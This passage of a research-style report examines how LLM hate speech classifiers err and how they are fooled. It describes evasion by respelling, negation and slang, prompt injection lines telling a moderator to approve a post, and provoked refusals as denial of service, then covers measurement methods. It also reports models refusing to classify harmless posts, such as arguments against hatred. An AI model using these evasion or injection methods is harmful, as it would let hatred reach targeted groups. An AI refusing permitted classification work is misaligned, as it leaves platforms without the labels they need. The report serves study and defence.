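# How wording and prompt manipulation make LLM hate speech classifiers fail

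## What is an LLM hate speech classifier, and how can it be wrong?

An LLM hate speech classifier is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that takes a text and instructions and returns a label such as "hateful" or "normal". Hate speech is, roughly, language that attacks people for belonging to a group defined by a characteristic such as race, religion, nationality or sexual orientation. Social media companies have long used detectors, which are automated systems that label text as hateful or not, and LLMs are the latest kind. They are attractive largely because a company can give them its rules in plain language and change those rules by editing a document.

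An LLM classifier can change its verdict when someone respells or rewords a post, phrases the instructions differently, or disputes the answer. These classifiers also make many mistakes when nobody interferes, and this report covers those first because the mistakes caused by interference build on them.

### From post to verdict

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual setup in a study of three moderation tasks from Meta's production data. Software combines an instruction, a policy and the content into one prompt, the text the model receives as input. The paper's example prompt also includes the account's name, bio, stated country, follower count and recent posts, so the model has more information than the post alone.

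Before the model processes the prompt, software splits it into tokens, which can be whole words, fragments of words or single characters, each with its own number in the model's vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, but a misspelling of it tends to break into several, and the model has to work from the fragments. The instruction, the policy and the post form one sequence of tokens. Headings or special markers may show where the post begins, but the model has only learned through training to treat the text before the marker as instructions and the text after it as material to classify, and it can fail to do so.

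The output in this system has three parts: a written chain of reasoning, a label, and a probability that goes with the label. The platform then compares the probability of a violation with a threshold, usually written τ, and flags the post if

P(violation | prompt) ≥ τ.

Engineers choose the threshold τ using posts whose correct labels they already know. If the model gives a post a 0.7 probability of being hate speech, the post is flagged at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9. Simpler set-ups skip the score and use the label the model writes.

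A classifier's score and its stated reasoning can both mislead. Liu and colleagues found that when a model reasons before it answers, its probabilities cluster near 0 and 1, because the reasoning has usually stated the conclusion before the model writes the label. A threshold then does not reliably separate confident verdicts from uncertain ones. They addressed this by sampling several chains of reasoning for the same post and averaging the results. They also found that when they rewarded a model only for correct final labels, its explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and it increasingly produced rationales to fit the label after the fact. A fluent explanation is therefore weak evidence that the model applied the policy.

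### Trained classifiers, commercial services and policy-following LLMs

Most older detectors are trained classifiers. Developers start with a language model that has already learned general patterns of language, and train it further on posts that people have labelled. The best-known starting model is BERT, which Google released in 2018, and others include its relatives, such as RoBERTa. The resulting detector needs no instructions because its definition of hate speech comes only from the labels. Changing the definition therefore requires new labels, and good ones take a long time to produce. Liu and colleagues report that at Meta, policy staff first label a few hundred examples, then expert reviewers train for a couple of months before producing a few hundred labels a week.

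A platform can also buy detection from a commercial moderation service. It sends each post to the vendor and gets back scores for the vendor's categories. The platform can usually set its own thresholds but can see little of the model or its training data. The social network Bluesky uses a vendor called Hive in this way. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) report in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* that Hive automates six of Bluesky's labels, all of them for sexual content, graphic media or self-harm. Human moderators assign the labels "rude", "threat" and "intolerance", the last of which is the closest to hate speech.

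LLM classifiers take their definition of hate speech from the prompt. Some are general models, and others have had extra training for moderation. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presented two specialised models, free to download, that interpret a developer's written policy when they classify text. The developer supplies the categories, definitions and thresholds, an approach that OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* calls "bring-your-own-policy".

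The newer of the three kinds are not always better. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* cites OpenAI's technical report as acknowledging that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples still beat OpenAI's policy-following models on complex tasks. On an internal OpenAI test with multiple policies, the larger of the two models reached 46.3% accuracy, slightly ahead of GPT-5 at 43.2%. Extra safety training can also make a model perform worse. Majumdar and colleagues tested Llama Guard, a safety model from Meta, on a random sample of Bluesky posts. It scored 0.14 on F1, a combined measure of the two kinds of error that runs from 0 to 1, while the general model Meta had built it from scored 0.44. Giving Llama Guard the full Bluesky policy did not close the gap.

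### Missed detections and false alarms

A detector can make two kinds of error. A missed detection (false negative) is a hateful text that the detector labels as normal, and a false alarm (false positive) is a normal text that it labels as hateful.

A neighbour posts in a local group, "Valdorians are all thieves. Keep them off our street." (Both the post and the nationality are invented.) If the detector labels the post normal, it stays up, and the Valdorian families on the street read it. A Valdorian mother then posts the same words in quotation marks and adds, "A man said this to my son today." If the detector labels her post hateful, the platform removes a complaint about abuse and may penalise her. Because the two posts share most of their words, a detector that relies on wording will get one of them wrong.

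A false alarm can affect far more than a single post. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that Meta's systems were deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake.

Lowering the threshold τ catches more hateful posts but also flags more innocent ones, and raising it does the reverse. How bad this tradeoff is depends heavily on how rare the target posts are. In a random sample of 1,000 Bluesky posts, Majumdar and colleagues judged that 27 (2.7%) broke the platform's rules. Bluesky's deployed system raised no false alarms on this sample but caught only 12% of the violations. Gemini 3.5, given the full policy, caught 67% of them, and 55% of the posts it flagged were real violations. That is about 18 violations caught, 9 missed and 15 false alarms. The false alarms were only about 1.5% of the normal posts but nearly half of the posts flagged.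 GPT-5.6 did worse, catching 58% of the violations and raising more than two false alarms for every correct flag. These figures are weak evidence about hate speech in particular, because the sample had only 27 violations and they covered every kind of harm on Bluesky. But rarity affects hate speech classifiers in the same way.

It also explains how a platform can publish two very different error figures that are both correct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of all content on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives an enforcement precision of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one enforcement action in eleven or twelve was a mistake. The first figure divides the mistakes by everything people posted, the second by everything Meta acted on. People post hundreds of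 billions of pieces of content in a quarter, so even a rate below 0.1% could mean hundreds of millions of wrongful removals. Neither figure isolates hate speech or counts missed detections.

### Why the correct label is often in dispute

All of this assumes that somebody knows the right answer. For hate speech that is a generous assumption.

Researchers do not share one definition of hate speech. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Guardians and Offenders*, a survey of 372 studies on LLMs and harmful content, collect separate definitions for toxic content, harassment, offensive language and biased content. They place hate speech under biased content and require its target to have a protected or socially salient attribute, such as race or religion. Under their definition of offensive language, whether a text qualifies can depend on the context and on how sensitive the targeted group is.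 A crude insult to a stranger can therefore count as offensive language but not hate speech, and a politely worded slander of a religion may count as hate speech but not offensive language. A classifier trained on one kind of label will look inaccurate when tested against the other.

Platforms' policies differ as well. Majumdar and colleagues counted the words in four moderation policies and found about 3,000 for Bluesky, 9,400 for X, 10,600 for TikTok and 26,300 for Meta. Policies also change over time. Meta rewrote its hate speech rules to allow posts targeting immigrants and LGBTQ people, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. After such a revision, a post that once broke the rules can become allowed, but a detector trained on the old labels keeps applying the old rule. Later sections cover how much the choice of definition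 changes an LLM's verdict.

Labels also depend on the people who apply the definition. For ModerationBench, a set of 4,000 Bluesky posts assembled by Majumdar and colleagues, two of the researchers labelled every post independently and a third settled their disagreements. The two had a Cohen's kappa of 0.813, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is high, but the annotators were colleagues on one project, and the task included nudity and gore, which are probably easier to agree on than intolerance. They disagreed with Bluesky more often than with each other. Of 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled, they judged about 16% to be safe.

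Models disagree in the same way. When the researchers gave two LLMs, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, the same full policy, Gemma often labelled a post "rude" when Qwen labelled it safe. When the models were asked which rules supported their answers, Gemma tended to cite the definition of "rude" and Qwen the exceptions to it, so both answers had some basis in the policy.

Even a platform and the body that reviews its decisions can disagree about what counts as hate speech. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, considered a deepfake video of a local politician that Meta had decided to leave on Facebook. The Board found that the video contained hate speech against refugees and overturned Meta's decision. A detector that labelled the video normal would have been right by Meta's original judgment but wrong by the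 Board's. Measuring manipulation therefore requires starting from texts whose labels are reasonably firm. Otherwise, a changed verdict may only show that the case was borderline.

### How platforms use LLMs in 2026

In March, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would deploy "more advanced AI systems" to enforce its rules across its apps and rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) identified the new tools as LLM-based. The change may be happening faster than the announcement suggested. Heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that LLMs have already replaced half of all human review requests, and that Meta aims to have them handle nine in ten moderation tasks for certain content types by the end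 of the year.

It is hard to tell from Meta's publications how well any of this works on hate speech. The early results in its March announcement concern scams, impersonation, account takeovers and sexual solicitation. In its enforcement report for the first half of 2026, Meta credits LLMs with a drop in adult nudity on Facebook. *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (Meta, 2026) promises that each system will take over only after it consistently outperforms existing methods, in tests that include a comparison with the company's most experienced reviewers. It also claims that the new systems understand regional code words, emoji meanings and slang, but its example is a fake sporting goods shop, not coded hate speech.

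The Oversight Board's co-chairs were less confident on this point. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and better coverage of neglected languages, but wrote that AI systems "still struggle with the nuances of sarcasm, humor and coded language". They asked Meta to publish the results of its testing, including its red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. On October 1, the Board opened a call for public comments, *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), on topics including how to test and audit LLM-based moderation. The Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's system and plans to draw on that access in guidance for the whole industry.

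In one reply, CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, warned that coded language, humour and disclaimers can make harmful posts look benign to a model without enough context. *Algorithmic gatekeepers*, by the civil society organisation ECNL, points out that most platforms use ready-made LLMs, so the concern extends beyond Meta. A weakness in one popular model may affect many sites at once.

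### Who can influence the verdict, and through which part of the input

The author of a post has the most obvious motive to fool the classifier. Authors control the wording and spelling, and in a prompt like Liu and colleagues describe, they also control the username, bio and recent posts. Changing a hateful text so that a detector labels it normal, while people still understand it as hateful, is called evasion. Because the post is in the same sequence of tokens as the policy, an author can also try to include text that the model will treat as an instruction. Authors can see whether a post stays up, but they rarely see the prompt or the score.

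The person who writes the instructions controls the definition, the examples, the answer format and often the threshold. The writer is usually a platform employee or researcher who wants correct labels, so any harm tends to be accidental. It can still be considerable. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) found that seemingly identical policy prompts produced different predictions for the same samples. Someone who wanted to skew the results could do so for every post at once by changing only the instructions.

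A user may appeal the classifier's first verdict, or a moderator or second model may review it. If the system passes the appeal or review back to the classifier and requests a new answer, that text becomes part of the input, and a confident but wrong objection may overturn a correct label. It is unclear how exposed the large platforms are to this. Meta did not explain in either of its two March statements whether the text of an appeal reaches the model that made the original decision. Both statements describe a key role for people in appeals of disabled accounts, but Constantin reported four months later that often the only way to appeal a wrongful ban was through more AI.

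## In what sense can a classifier be jailbroken?

A jailbreak is usually an input that gets a chatbot to do something its safety rules forbid, such as helping with a crime. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a test of how well AI systems withstand such inputs, treats jailbreaks as prompt manipulation intended to evade a safety policy. An LLM classifier normally produces only a label, so it is unclear what jailbreaking one would mean.

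Roy, Harshavardhan and colleagues (2023) applied the word "jailbreak" to classifiers in *Probing LLMs for hate speech detection*. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and text-davinci-003 and Google's Flan-T5-large, grouped the posts that the models mislabelled by type, and wrote that these weak points "automatically constitute 'jailbreak' prompts". All three models are long out of date, so the paper is now mainly useful as history and as a list of weaknesses to look for in newer models.

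### How Roy and colleagues built their typology

The study used posts from three sources that people had already labelled: 1,924 social media posts from HateXplain, marked as hate speech, offensive or normal; 2,147 tweets by American extremist groups from the implicit hate dataset; and 2,000 online comments, half of them toxic, from ToxicSpans and its parent dataset. For many of the harmful posts, annotators had also recorded a reason, either by marking the offending words (in HateXplain and ToxicSpans) or by writing out what the tweet implied (in the implicit hate dataset).

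The typology took four steps:

1. Roy and colleagues gave each model definitions of the labels and asked for a label and an explanation.
2. They ranked the posts by how poorly the model's explanation matched the human one. For full sentences they used BERTScore, which compares meaning, and for marked words they used BLEU, which counts shared sequences of words. They selected 80 posts with low scores, apparently from each dataset, and kept those that all three models had put on the wrong side of the line between harmful and normal.
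3. They grouped these posts with a topic model called latent Dirichlet allocation, which looks for sets of words that tend to occur together. The user has to choose the number of topics in advance, and they chose three per dataset.
4. Two hate speech researchers named each group from its most probable words, and three experts then agreed unanimously on the names.

The result was nine types.

| Error type | Dataset | Wrong verdict | What the posts looked like |
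|---|---|---|---|
| The word "racist" | Implicit hate | False alarm | Remarks about racism or about who is racist |
| Pro-white sentiment | Implicit hate | False alarm | Complaints on behalf of white people that annotators did not consider hateful |
| Sensitive words | Implicit hate | False alarm | News and opinion with words such as "blacks" or "antifa" |
| Ideology | ToxicSpans | False alarm | Partisan comments about politicians |
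| Fact-checking | ToxicSpans | False alarm | Comments that dispute or correct political news |
| Negation | HateXplain | Missed detection | Posts with "no", "neither" or "nor" |
| Unknown slang | HateXplain | Missed detection | Insults that the models did not know |
| Several meanings | HateXplain | Missed detection | Words with a slang sense beside another one |
| Implied hostility | ToxicSpans | Missed detection | Insinuation without an open insult |

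Some of these are clearly model errors. All three models flagged a tweet that did little more than compare black and white unemployment rates. But the typology is less reliable than the table makes it look. Fitting three topics to each of three datasets produces nine groups whatever the posts contain. The topic model also groups posts by subject, which may have nothing to do with why a model misclassified them. The ten words listed for the "negation" group include "toxic", "masculinity" and "women" but no negation, so the name presumably came from reading the posts. It is also unclear which kind of error this group represents, because the paper's introduction describes negation as a cause of false alarms, while its analysis and examples show missed detections.

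The ranking is also odd for false alarms, because normal posts have no human explanation to compare with the model's. Elsewhere in the paper, Roy and colleagues used the whole post as its own explanation. If they did the same here, the ranking of normal posts mostly measured how closely the model's explanation repeated the post.

A subtler problem is that keeping only the posts every model got wrong can select disputed labels along with real weaknesses. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four current LLM classifiers on HateCheck, a suite of 3,728 short English texts written to test hate speech detectors. All four models were wrong on 26 texts, when about 3 would be expected if their errors were independent. In 24 of the 26, the models had flagged abuse of an individual or of a target that HateCheck does not count as a protected group. The models applied a broader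 definition of hate speech than HateCheck does, so these errors were disagreements about the definition.

That seems to have happened in 2023 as well. One of the two examples for "several meanings" reads like the caption to a photograph of a lesbian bar in Paris, and it contains a word that some people use as a slur and others use to describe themselves. The annotators labelled it offensive and the models labelled it normal, which is hard to call a weakness in the models.

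### Is a list of mistakes a list of jailbreaks?

The jailbreak framing has some merit. The three models came from two companies but shared all of the selected mistakes, so someone writing a post might expect a trick to work without knowing which model a platform uses. Adding a negation, a slang word, a double meaning or a hint takes no technical skill or access to the model. Platforms can use this list of techniques to write test cases and decide what training examples to collect. Security researchers routinely treat a known weakness as a problem before anyone has exploited it, and Roy and colleagues could fairly say they did the same.

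The word "automatically" is too strong, because five of the nine types are false alarms, and someone posting hate speech gains nothing from learning that a model wrongly flags unemployment statistics. False alarms could only help someone who wanted innocent posts taken down.

The other four might help a hateful author. Such an author would take a hateful post that the models had caught, add a negation or a slang word, and check whether the verdict changed, but Roy and colleagues did not try this. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* requires this kind of comparison. Its testers give the system an unmodified "seed prompt" and then a transformed version, and they count a jailbreak only if safety gets worse. A post that the model mislabels from the start has no such baseline, so it is not evidence that rewording a post can cause a mistake.

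The evidence is also thin. The posts were ordinary ones that predated the experiment, and nobody wrote them to fool these models. The paper gives no count for any of the nine types, so readers can't tell how many errors negation explained. The models were also poor classifiers. With the plainest prompt, GPT-3.5 had an F1 score of only 0.39 on HateXplain, and a model that is wrong that often will make errors that fit almost any category.

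Finally, a classifier that mislabels a post is doing a permitted task badly, whereas a chatbot that helps with a crime is breaking a rule. How much this objection to the word "jailbreak" matters depends on whose rules a jailbreak has to break, a question that a second paper from 2023 answers more carefully.

### A definition based on what the developer wants

Rao, Vashistha and colleagues (2023), in *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience*, describe an application built on a language model M. The developer writes a prompt p, such as an instruction to label posts, and an end user supplies an input x, such as a post. The software joins the two, and the output is

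y = M(p · x),

where the dot means that one text follows the other. The model is "aligned" in their sense if the output follows the developer's intent, and "misaligned" if it does not. An attack is a deliberate attempt to cause misalignment, and a jailbreak is an attack in which someone supplies malicious text for that purpose.

Under this definition, a jailbreak does not have to produce anything dangerous. The example given with the definition is a translation tool that a user persuades to translate into the wrong language. A classifier can be jailbroken in the same way, because its developer wants correct labels. This makes the objection that a wrong label breaks no rule much weaker. Whether an input counts as a jailbreak then depends on intent, and the posts in Roy and colleagues' typology do not count because nobody wrote them to mislead a model.

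Rao and colleagues classify jailbreaks along two independent lines. One is the linguistic level at which the attacker changes the text:

- Orthographic techniques change the spelling, script or encoding.
- Lexical techniques depend on particular words or strings.
- Morpho-syntactic techniques use sentence structure, for example an unfinished sentence that the model tends to complete.
- Semantic techniques work through meaning. They include direct orders to drop the original task, and example posts with deliberately wrong labels.
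- Pragmatic techniques use context, such as role play or insistent pleading.

The scheme also classifies attacks by what the attacker wants, which can be leaked information, forbidden content, or what Rao and colleagues call performance degradation, which means making the system worse at a task it can do. Someone who wants a hateful post labelled normal is aiming for performance degradation. Separating method from purpose is useful because the same technique can serve different aims. An author might respell a slur to get a post past a moderator, or respell an instruction to extract the developer's prompt. The scheme fits posts that contain no instruction less well, since most of the paper's examples are commands to the model.

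Labelling hate speech was one of the four tasks in their experiments, along with translation, summarising and writing code. They wrote 55 jailbreaks by hand and combined 37 of them with 100 ordinary inputs each. To detect successful jailbreaks on the hate speech task, a simple program checked whether the output contained one of the two permitted labels. This check cannot detect the most important attack for moderation, in which an attacker gets the model to label a hateful post as normal, because the output is still a permitted label.

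They also asked GPT-4 to judge whether the model had stuck to its task, and its judgments barely agreed with the program's. For GPT-3.5 on hate speech, the program counted 15 successful attacks in 1,109 outputs and GPT-4 counted 690. The true figure is probably in between, because GPT-4 often mistook the attack for the original task and sometimes fell for the attack itself. When people checked a sample of outputs from all four tasks, they found that GPT-3.5 had strayed from its task in 34% of cases and had done what the attacker wanted in 18%. The models are as old as Roy and colleagues', so the rates are weak evidence about current systems, but the measurement problem remains. A test of a classifier has to compare its labels with the correct ones, not just check that it still produces labels.

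### Error, evasion, injection and refusal

People use "jailbreak" for at least four kinds of classifier failure. The invented post from earlier, "Valdorians are all thieves. Keep them off our street", can illustrate all of them.

In an ordinary error, someone posts a hateful sentence without trying to evade the classifier, and the model labels it normal. Such errors can still be predictable enough to benefit someone. Wang and Song put seven group names into 421 otherwise identical templates, and one model, Hy4 Preview, missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about the other groups. It labelled "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. Someone hostile to women would therefore get past this model more often than someone hostile to the other groups, without rewording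 anything.

Evasion begins with a post that the model classifies correctly. Someone then respells or rewords the post until the model labels it normal. The model is still classifying the post, but the new wording misleads it. Roy and colleagues' four types of missed detection are best seen as possible ways to evade a classifier. Testing them would require rewriting posts that the model had caught.

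With prompt injection, a user can leave the wording of a hateful post unchanged and add a line telling the moderation system to approve it. If this works, the model has treated part of the post as an instruction, though it may still have recognised the hatred. Better knowledge of slang would not prevent this failure. Separating instructions from posts more reliably might, but it would not help the model recognise a misspelled slur.

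Security researchers disagree about whether a jailbreak differs from a prompt injection. Rao and colleagues use the two terms for the same thing. *Evaluating the efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* (2025) separates them by the attacker's goal: a jailbreak is meant to break the model's safety guardrails, while an injection manipulates the input for some other purpose, such as leaking data or corrupting the application's answers. By that test, a line that tricks a classifier into approving a post is an injection, not a jailbreak. According to an OECD summary, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, covers evasion under predictive AI and prompt injection under generative AI. An LLM classifier fits both categories because it is a generative model used for a predictive task. It therefore has the weaknesses of both, whereas an older trained classifier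 has no instructions for a post to override.

A classifier can also fail in a different way, by refusing. The model returns an apology instead of a label because its safety training trained it to avoid offensive text. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026) reports that GPT-5 refused 261 samples, or 22%, in a test of hate detection in multimodal content. Some refusals concerned harmless material, such as posts arguing against hatred. Safety training seems to cause similar refusals in related tasks. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine LLMs on rewriting hateful posts in inoffensive language, and one model refused about a third of the posts from HateXplain.

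When a model refuses to classify a post, researchers have to decide how to score the refusal. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025) counted all 144 refusals in its experiment as "hateful". That is a reasonable guess, but it counts every refusal of a harmless post as a false alarm and every refusal of a hateful one as a correct detection. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) found that Mistral refused so often that they used software to constrain its output to a set format. This yields an answer every time, although some answers may be little better than guesses.

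Platforms must also decide what to do when the classifier returns no label. If they leave the post up, its author can benefit from provoking a refusal. Rao and colleagues classify this kind of attack, in which the model outputs little or nothing, as "denial of service".

Refusal is also the only one of the four failures caused by the model's own safety rules. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* cut GPT-5's refusals to 6.5% by presenting the task as a debate over evidence, with one part of the system acting as prosecutor. Getting a model to handle material that it was trained to avoid for safety reasons is close to what "jailbreak" means for chatbots, except that here the developer does it, and only to get a label.

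### Which of the nine types persist in newer models

Later studies have found versions of all four types of missed detection in newer models, but some of them now also cause false alarms.

Negation is the clearest case. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini, in eight languages used in Southeast Asia. Without extra training, the models tended to flag sentences that deny something hateful, such as "No Valdorian is a thief". On a second set of more colloquial test posts, they also struggled with hatred expressed by denying something good, such as "Valdorians are not decent people". These results give some later support to both of Roy and colleagues' accounts of negation, one in their introduction and the other in their analysis.

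Slang was among the hardest categories for the models in Ng and colleagues' study. This confirms that slang can cause classifiers to fail, but mostly in languages with little training data. It does not show that a current model would miss long-established English slang, and a brand-new insult poses a different problem from a rare one. The study also found uneven results on implied hostility, which other researchers have examined in much more detail.

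Words with several meanings still cause errors, but the pattern has partly reversed. In 2023 the models missed a slang sense, whereas now they often mistake a word for a slur when none is intended. Wang and Song found that false alarms on statements about gay people were concentrated in texts with reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves, and texts with words that only look like slurs.

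Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, studied reclaimed slurs by testing four general LLMs, including GPT-4o, and four systems built for moderation. They used 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs and labelled by at least five members of the community concerned. The systems' agreement with the community's majority label, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance. Agreement was lowest for the slur reclaimed by Black people. Errors went both ways. OpenAI's moderation model gave high hate scores to many reclaimed uses and scores near zero to many insulting uses of a slur against women. Such near-chance agreement is poor, even though these models are older than Wang and Song's and the task is unusually hard because the right answer can depend on who is speaking.

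Results on false alarms are more mixed. Newer models seem to have largely stopped flagging posts for sensitive words alone. But GLM-5.3-Flash, one of the models Wang and Song tested, wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people, mostly because of reclaimed slurs. For each of the other six groups, the figure was at most 3.6%.

MiniMax M3.1 Flash, another of their models, still flagged 27 of 173 texts that quoted hate speech to challenge it, even though its explanations mentioned the quotation. Ng and colleagues' models scored lowest on this kind of text. These texts are also the closest thing to a retest of posts with the word "racist", since people who object to racism often quote it, but a post can call someone a racist without quoting anything.

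The nearest evidence on fact-checking remarks comes from *DART* (2026), a study of how to train LLMs to answer questions about differences between groups more accurately. Automatic detectors flagged 68% of a set of such answers, and still flagged 46% after another model had rewritten them to sound less hateful. *DART* attributes this to detectors reacting to words, since an answer can hardly refute a claim about a group without naming the group. However, the study had selected the answers whose hate scores had risen most, and the detectors were not LLM classifiers.

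The studies cited here do not retest the pro-white or ideological types. The correct label is also hardest to agree on for these types, because one annotator may read a text as political opinion and another as veiled hostility.

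## How do researchers measure whether a classifier can be fooled?

To show that a classifier can be fooled, researchers need texts with reliable labels and a rule for counting failures. Both are hard to get right. Two teams could test the same detector on the same rewritten posts and correctly calculate failure rates of 20% and 44% because they used different labels or counting rules.

### Testing one phenomenon at a time

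A functional test, a term from software engineering, checks one specific behaviour using inputs whose correct output is known. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020), in *HateCheck*, applied the method to hate speech because an average score on ordinary test data does not reveal which kinds of post a detector gets wrong. They built their suite in four steps:

1. They listed 59 candidate behaviours, drawn from earlier research and from interviews with 21 employees of British, German and American organisations that work on online hate.
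2. They kept 29 that they could test with short English texts whose labels few people would dispute. They left out humour because people disagree about when a joke is hateful.
3. They wrote the texts, mostly from templates with a slot for the group's name, so that seven groups appear in the same sentences. Eighteen tests contain hateful texts. The other eleven contain normal texts that resemble hateful ones, such as "I love Valdorians" beside "I hate Valdorians".
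4. Five annotators labelled each text. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the researchers dropped the text and everything else made from its template. This left 3,728 of the original 3,901.

They then tested four detectors, all now old. The best was Perspective, a commercial service from Google's Jigsaw unit. It correctly classified 89.5% of the hateful texts but only 48.2% of the non-hateful ones, and just 3.8% of those that negate a hateful statement, such as "No Valdorian deserves to die". It apparently reacted to the hostile phrase without accounting for the "No".

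This weakness doesn't show in its overall accuracy of 76.6%. That is only about 8 percentage points better than a detector that flagged everything, which would score 69% because 69% of the texts in HateCheck are hateful. The two BERT classifiers in the study scored 63% and 60%.

HateCheck can reveal a detector's weaknesses, but a good score shows only that the detector didn't have those weaknesses on those particular texts. Röttger and colleagues call this "negative predictive power". The texts have also been public for years, so a current LLM may have seen them in training.

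*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the method to ten other languages, with up to 27 tests in each. It leaves out reclaimed slurs and harmless words that look like slurs, since most of the languages have no direct equivalents. *GPT-HateCheck* (2024) used GPT-3.5 instead of people to write the test cases, and a second model to filter them. It left out the misspelling tests on the grounds that spelling is not specific to hate speech. As a result, it cannot test one of the simplest ways to evade a detector.

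LLM-written tests cost little to produce, but they may not test what they are meant to. Ng and colleagues made tests for Southeast Asian languages both from translated templates and with an LLM. Native speakers checked 16,415 of the template-based texts, but only 400 of the 19,802 LLM-written ones. Those 400 were scored on whether they tested the intended phenomenon, and the average ranged from 0.47 in Indonesian to 0.70 in Thai, where 1 would mean that every text did. A detector that does badly on an LLM-written "negation" test may therefore be failing for reasons that have little to do with negation. The choice of LLM can also skew the texts. The researchers picked theirs partly because it refused fewer requests, but they warn that safety rules still limited what it would write.

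### Comparing a post with its altered copy

To show that a misspelling such as "I haet Valdorians" causes a missed detection, researchers have to compare results with and without it, as they do with jailbreaks. They use the same instructions and settings to run the detector on matched pairs, each consisting of an original post and a copy altered in one controlled way. For example, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this in *SinoGlyphBench* with Chinese characters rewritten as similar-looking shapes.

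In these misspelling pairs, the correct label stays the same, so a good detector should give both versions the same label. In HateCheck's pairs, "hate" becomes "love" and the correct label changes, so the detector's label should change too. Researchers need both kinds because a crude detector that flagged every mention of Valdorians would pass every misspelling pair that left the group's name intact, but fail every pair where "hate" becomes "love".

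### People try to fool the model, and the model learns from it

A fixed test cannot adapt to the detector, but people can. Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, recruited 20 annotators to write texts over four rounds that would fool a classifier based on RoBERTa:

1. The researchers trained the first classifier on about 469,000 texts from 11 existing datasets.
2. Annotators entered hateful and normal texts of their own, saw the verdict immediately, and used it to plan their next attempts.
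3. Other annotators checked the labels, and experts settled the disputed cases.
4. The researchers trained a new classifier with the added texts, and the annotators started again on that one.

From the second round on, annotators created half the texts by editing an existing entry just enough to reverse its correct label, for instance by replacing an ethnic group with the local council. In the last two rounds, they also took inspiration from real posts on hate sites.

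The share of texts that fooled the current classifier fell from 54.7% in the first round to 34.3%, 27.8% and finally 27.7%. It is unclear how much of this fall came from better classifiers. The first round had no edited copies, and annotators wrote the later ones without seeing any verdicts, so some of the early fall may have come from less targeted texts. But the annotators were also getting better at the job, which would hide some of the improvement.

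The classifiers missed 49.2% of the hateful texts in the first round, then 29.7%, 35.1% and 31.7% in the next three. They wrongly flagged 64.6% of the normal texts in the first round, then 38.9%, 20.5% and 23.7%. (The paper's discussion attaches some of these figures to the wrong label, but the number of texts in each class shows which label is correct.) Between the second and fourth rounds, the classifiers wrongly flagged fewer normal texts, but hateful texts written to fool them got through about as often.

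Accuracy on HateCheck rose from 60% for the first classifier to 95% for the last, but Vidgen and colleagues point out that the test was not fully independent. In the second round, they had given annotators a list of known weaknesses to exploit, and HateCheck tests many of the same ones. They also found that scores dropped substantially on texts by annotators whose writing was not in the training data. The classifier had apparently learned some of the annotators' habits along with the task.

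### A language model writes texts to fool the detector

Human writers are slow and expensive, so Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3 to generate the statements in *ToxiGen*, about 274,000 of them on 13 minority groups. They gave the model a set of either neutral or subtly hostile sentences about a group, and it produced similar ones. Almost none of the generated statements contain slurs or swear words.

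For about 14,000 of the statements, they added a method called ALICE, which uses a detector to steer GPT-3 as it builds a sentence. ALICE scores several possible continuations by combining the probability GPT-3 gives each one with the probability the detector gives the wrong label. To produce missed detections, the researchers started from hostile examples and favoured continuations that the detector scored as harmless. For false alarms, they started from neutral examples and favoured continuations that it scored as toxic.

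Researchers used each of 125 prompts to generate one statement with ALICE and one without. HateBERT, a BERT-based detector, misclassified 26.4% of the ALICE statements and 16.8% of the others. But human annotators judged only 25 of the 62 ALICE statements generated from hostile examples to be toxic, compared with 42 of the 62 generated without it. By pushing these statements towards a "harmless" score, ALICE had often made them harmless. Anyone who assumed that a hostile prompt always produces a hostile statement would therefore count many correct verdicts as missed detections.

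### One attack, three failure rates

Rewriting an existing post can also remove its hatred, in which case the result depends on which posts researchers count. They commonly use three measures.

The attack success rate is the share of attacked texts that the detector gets wrong:

attack success rate = attacked texts that the detector gets wrong ÷ attacked texts counted

Everything depends on the last word, "counted". The flip rate is stricter, because it only includes texts that the detector originally got right:

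flip rate = texts right before and wrong after ÷ texts right before

The change in missed detections compares two error rates:

change = (missed ÷ hateful) after − (missed ÷ hateful) before

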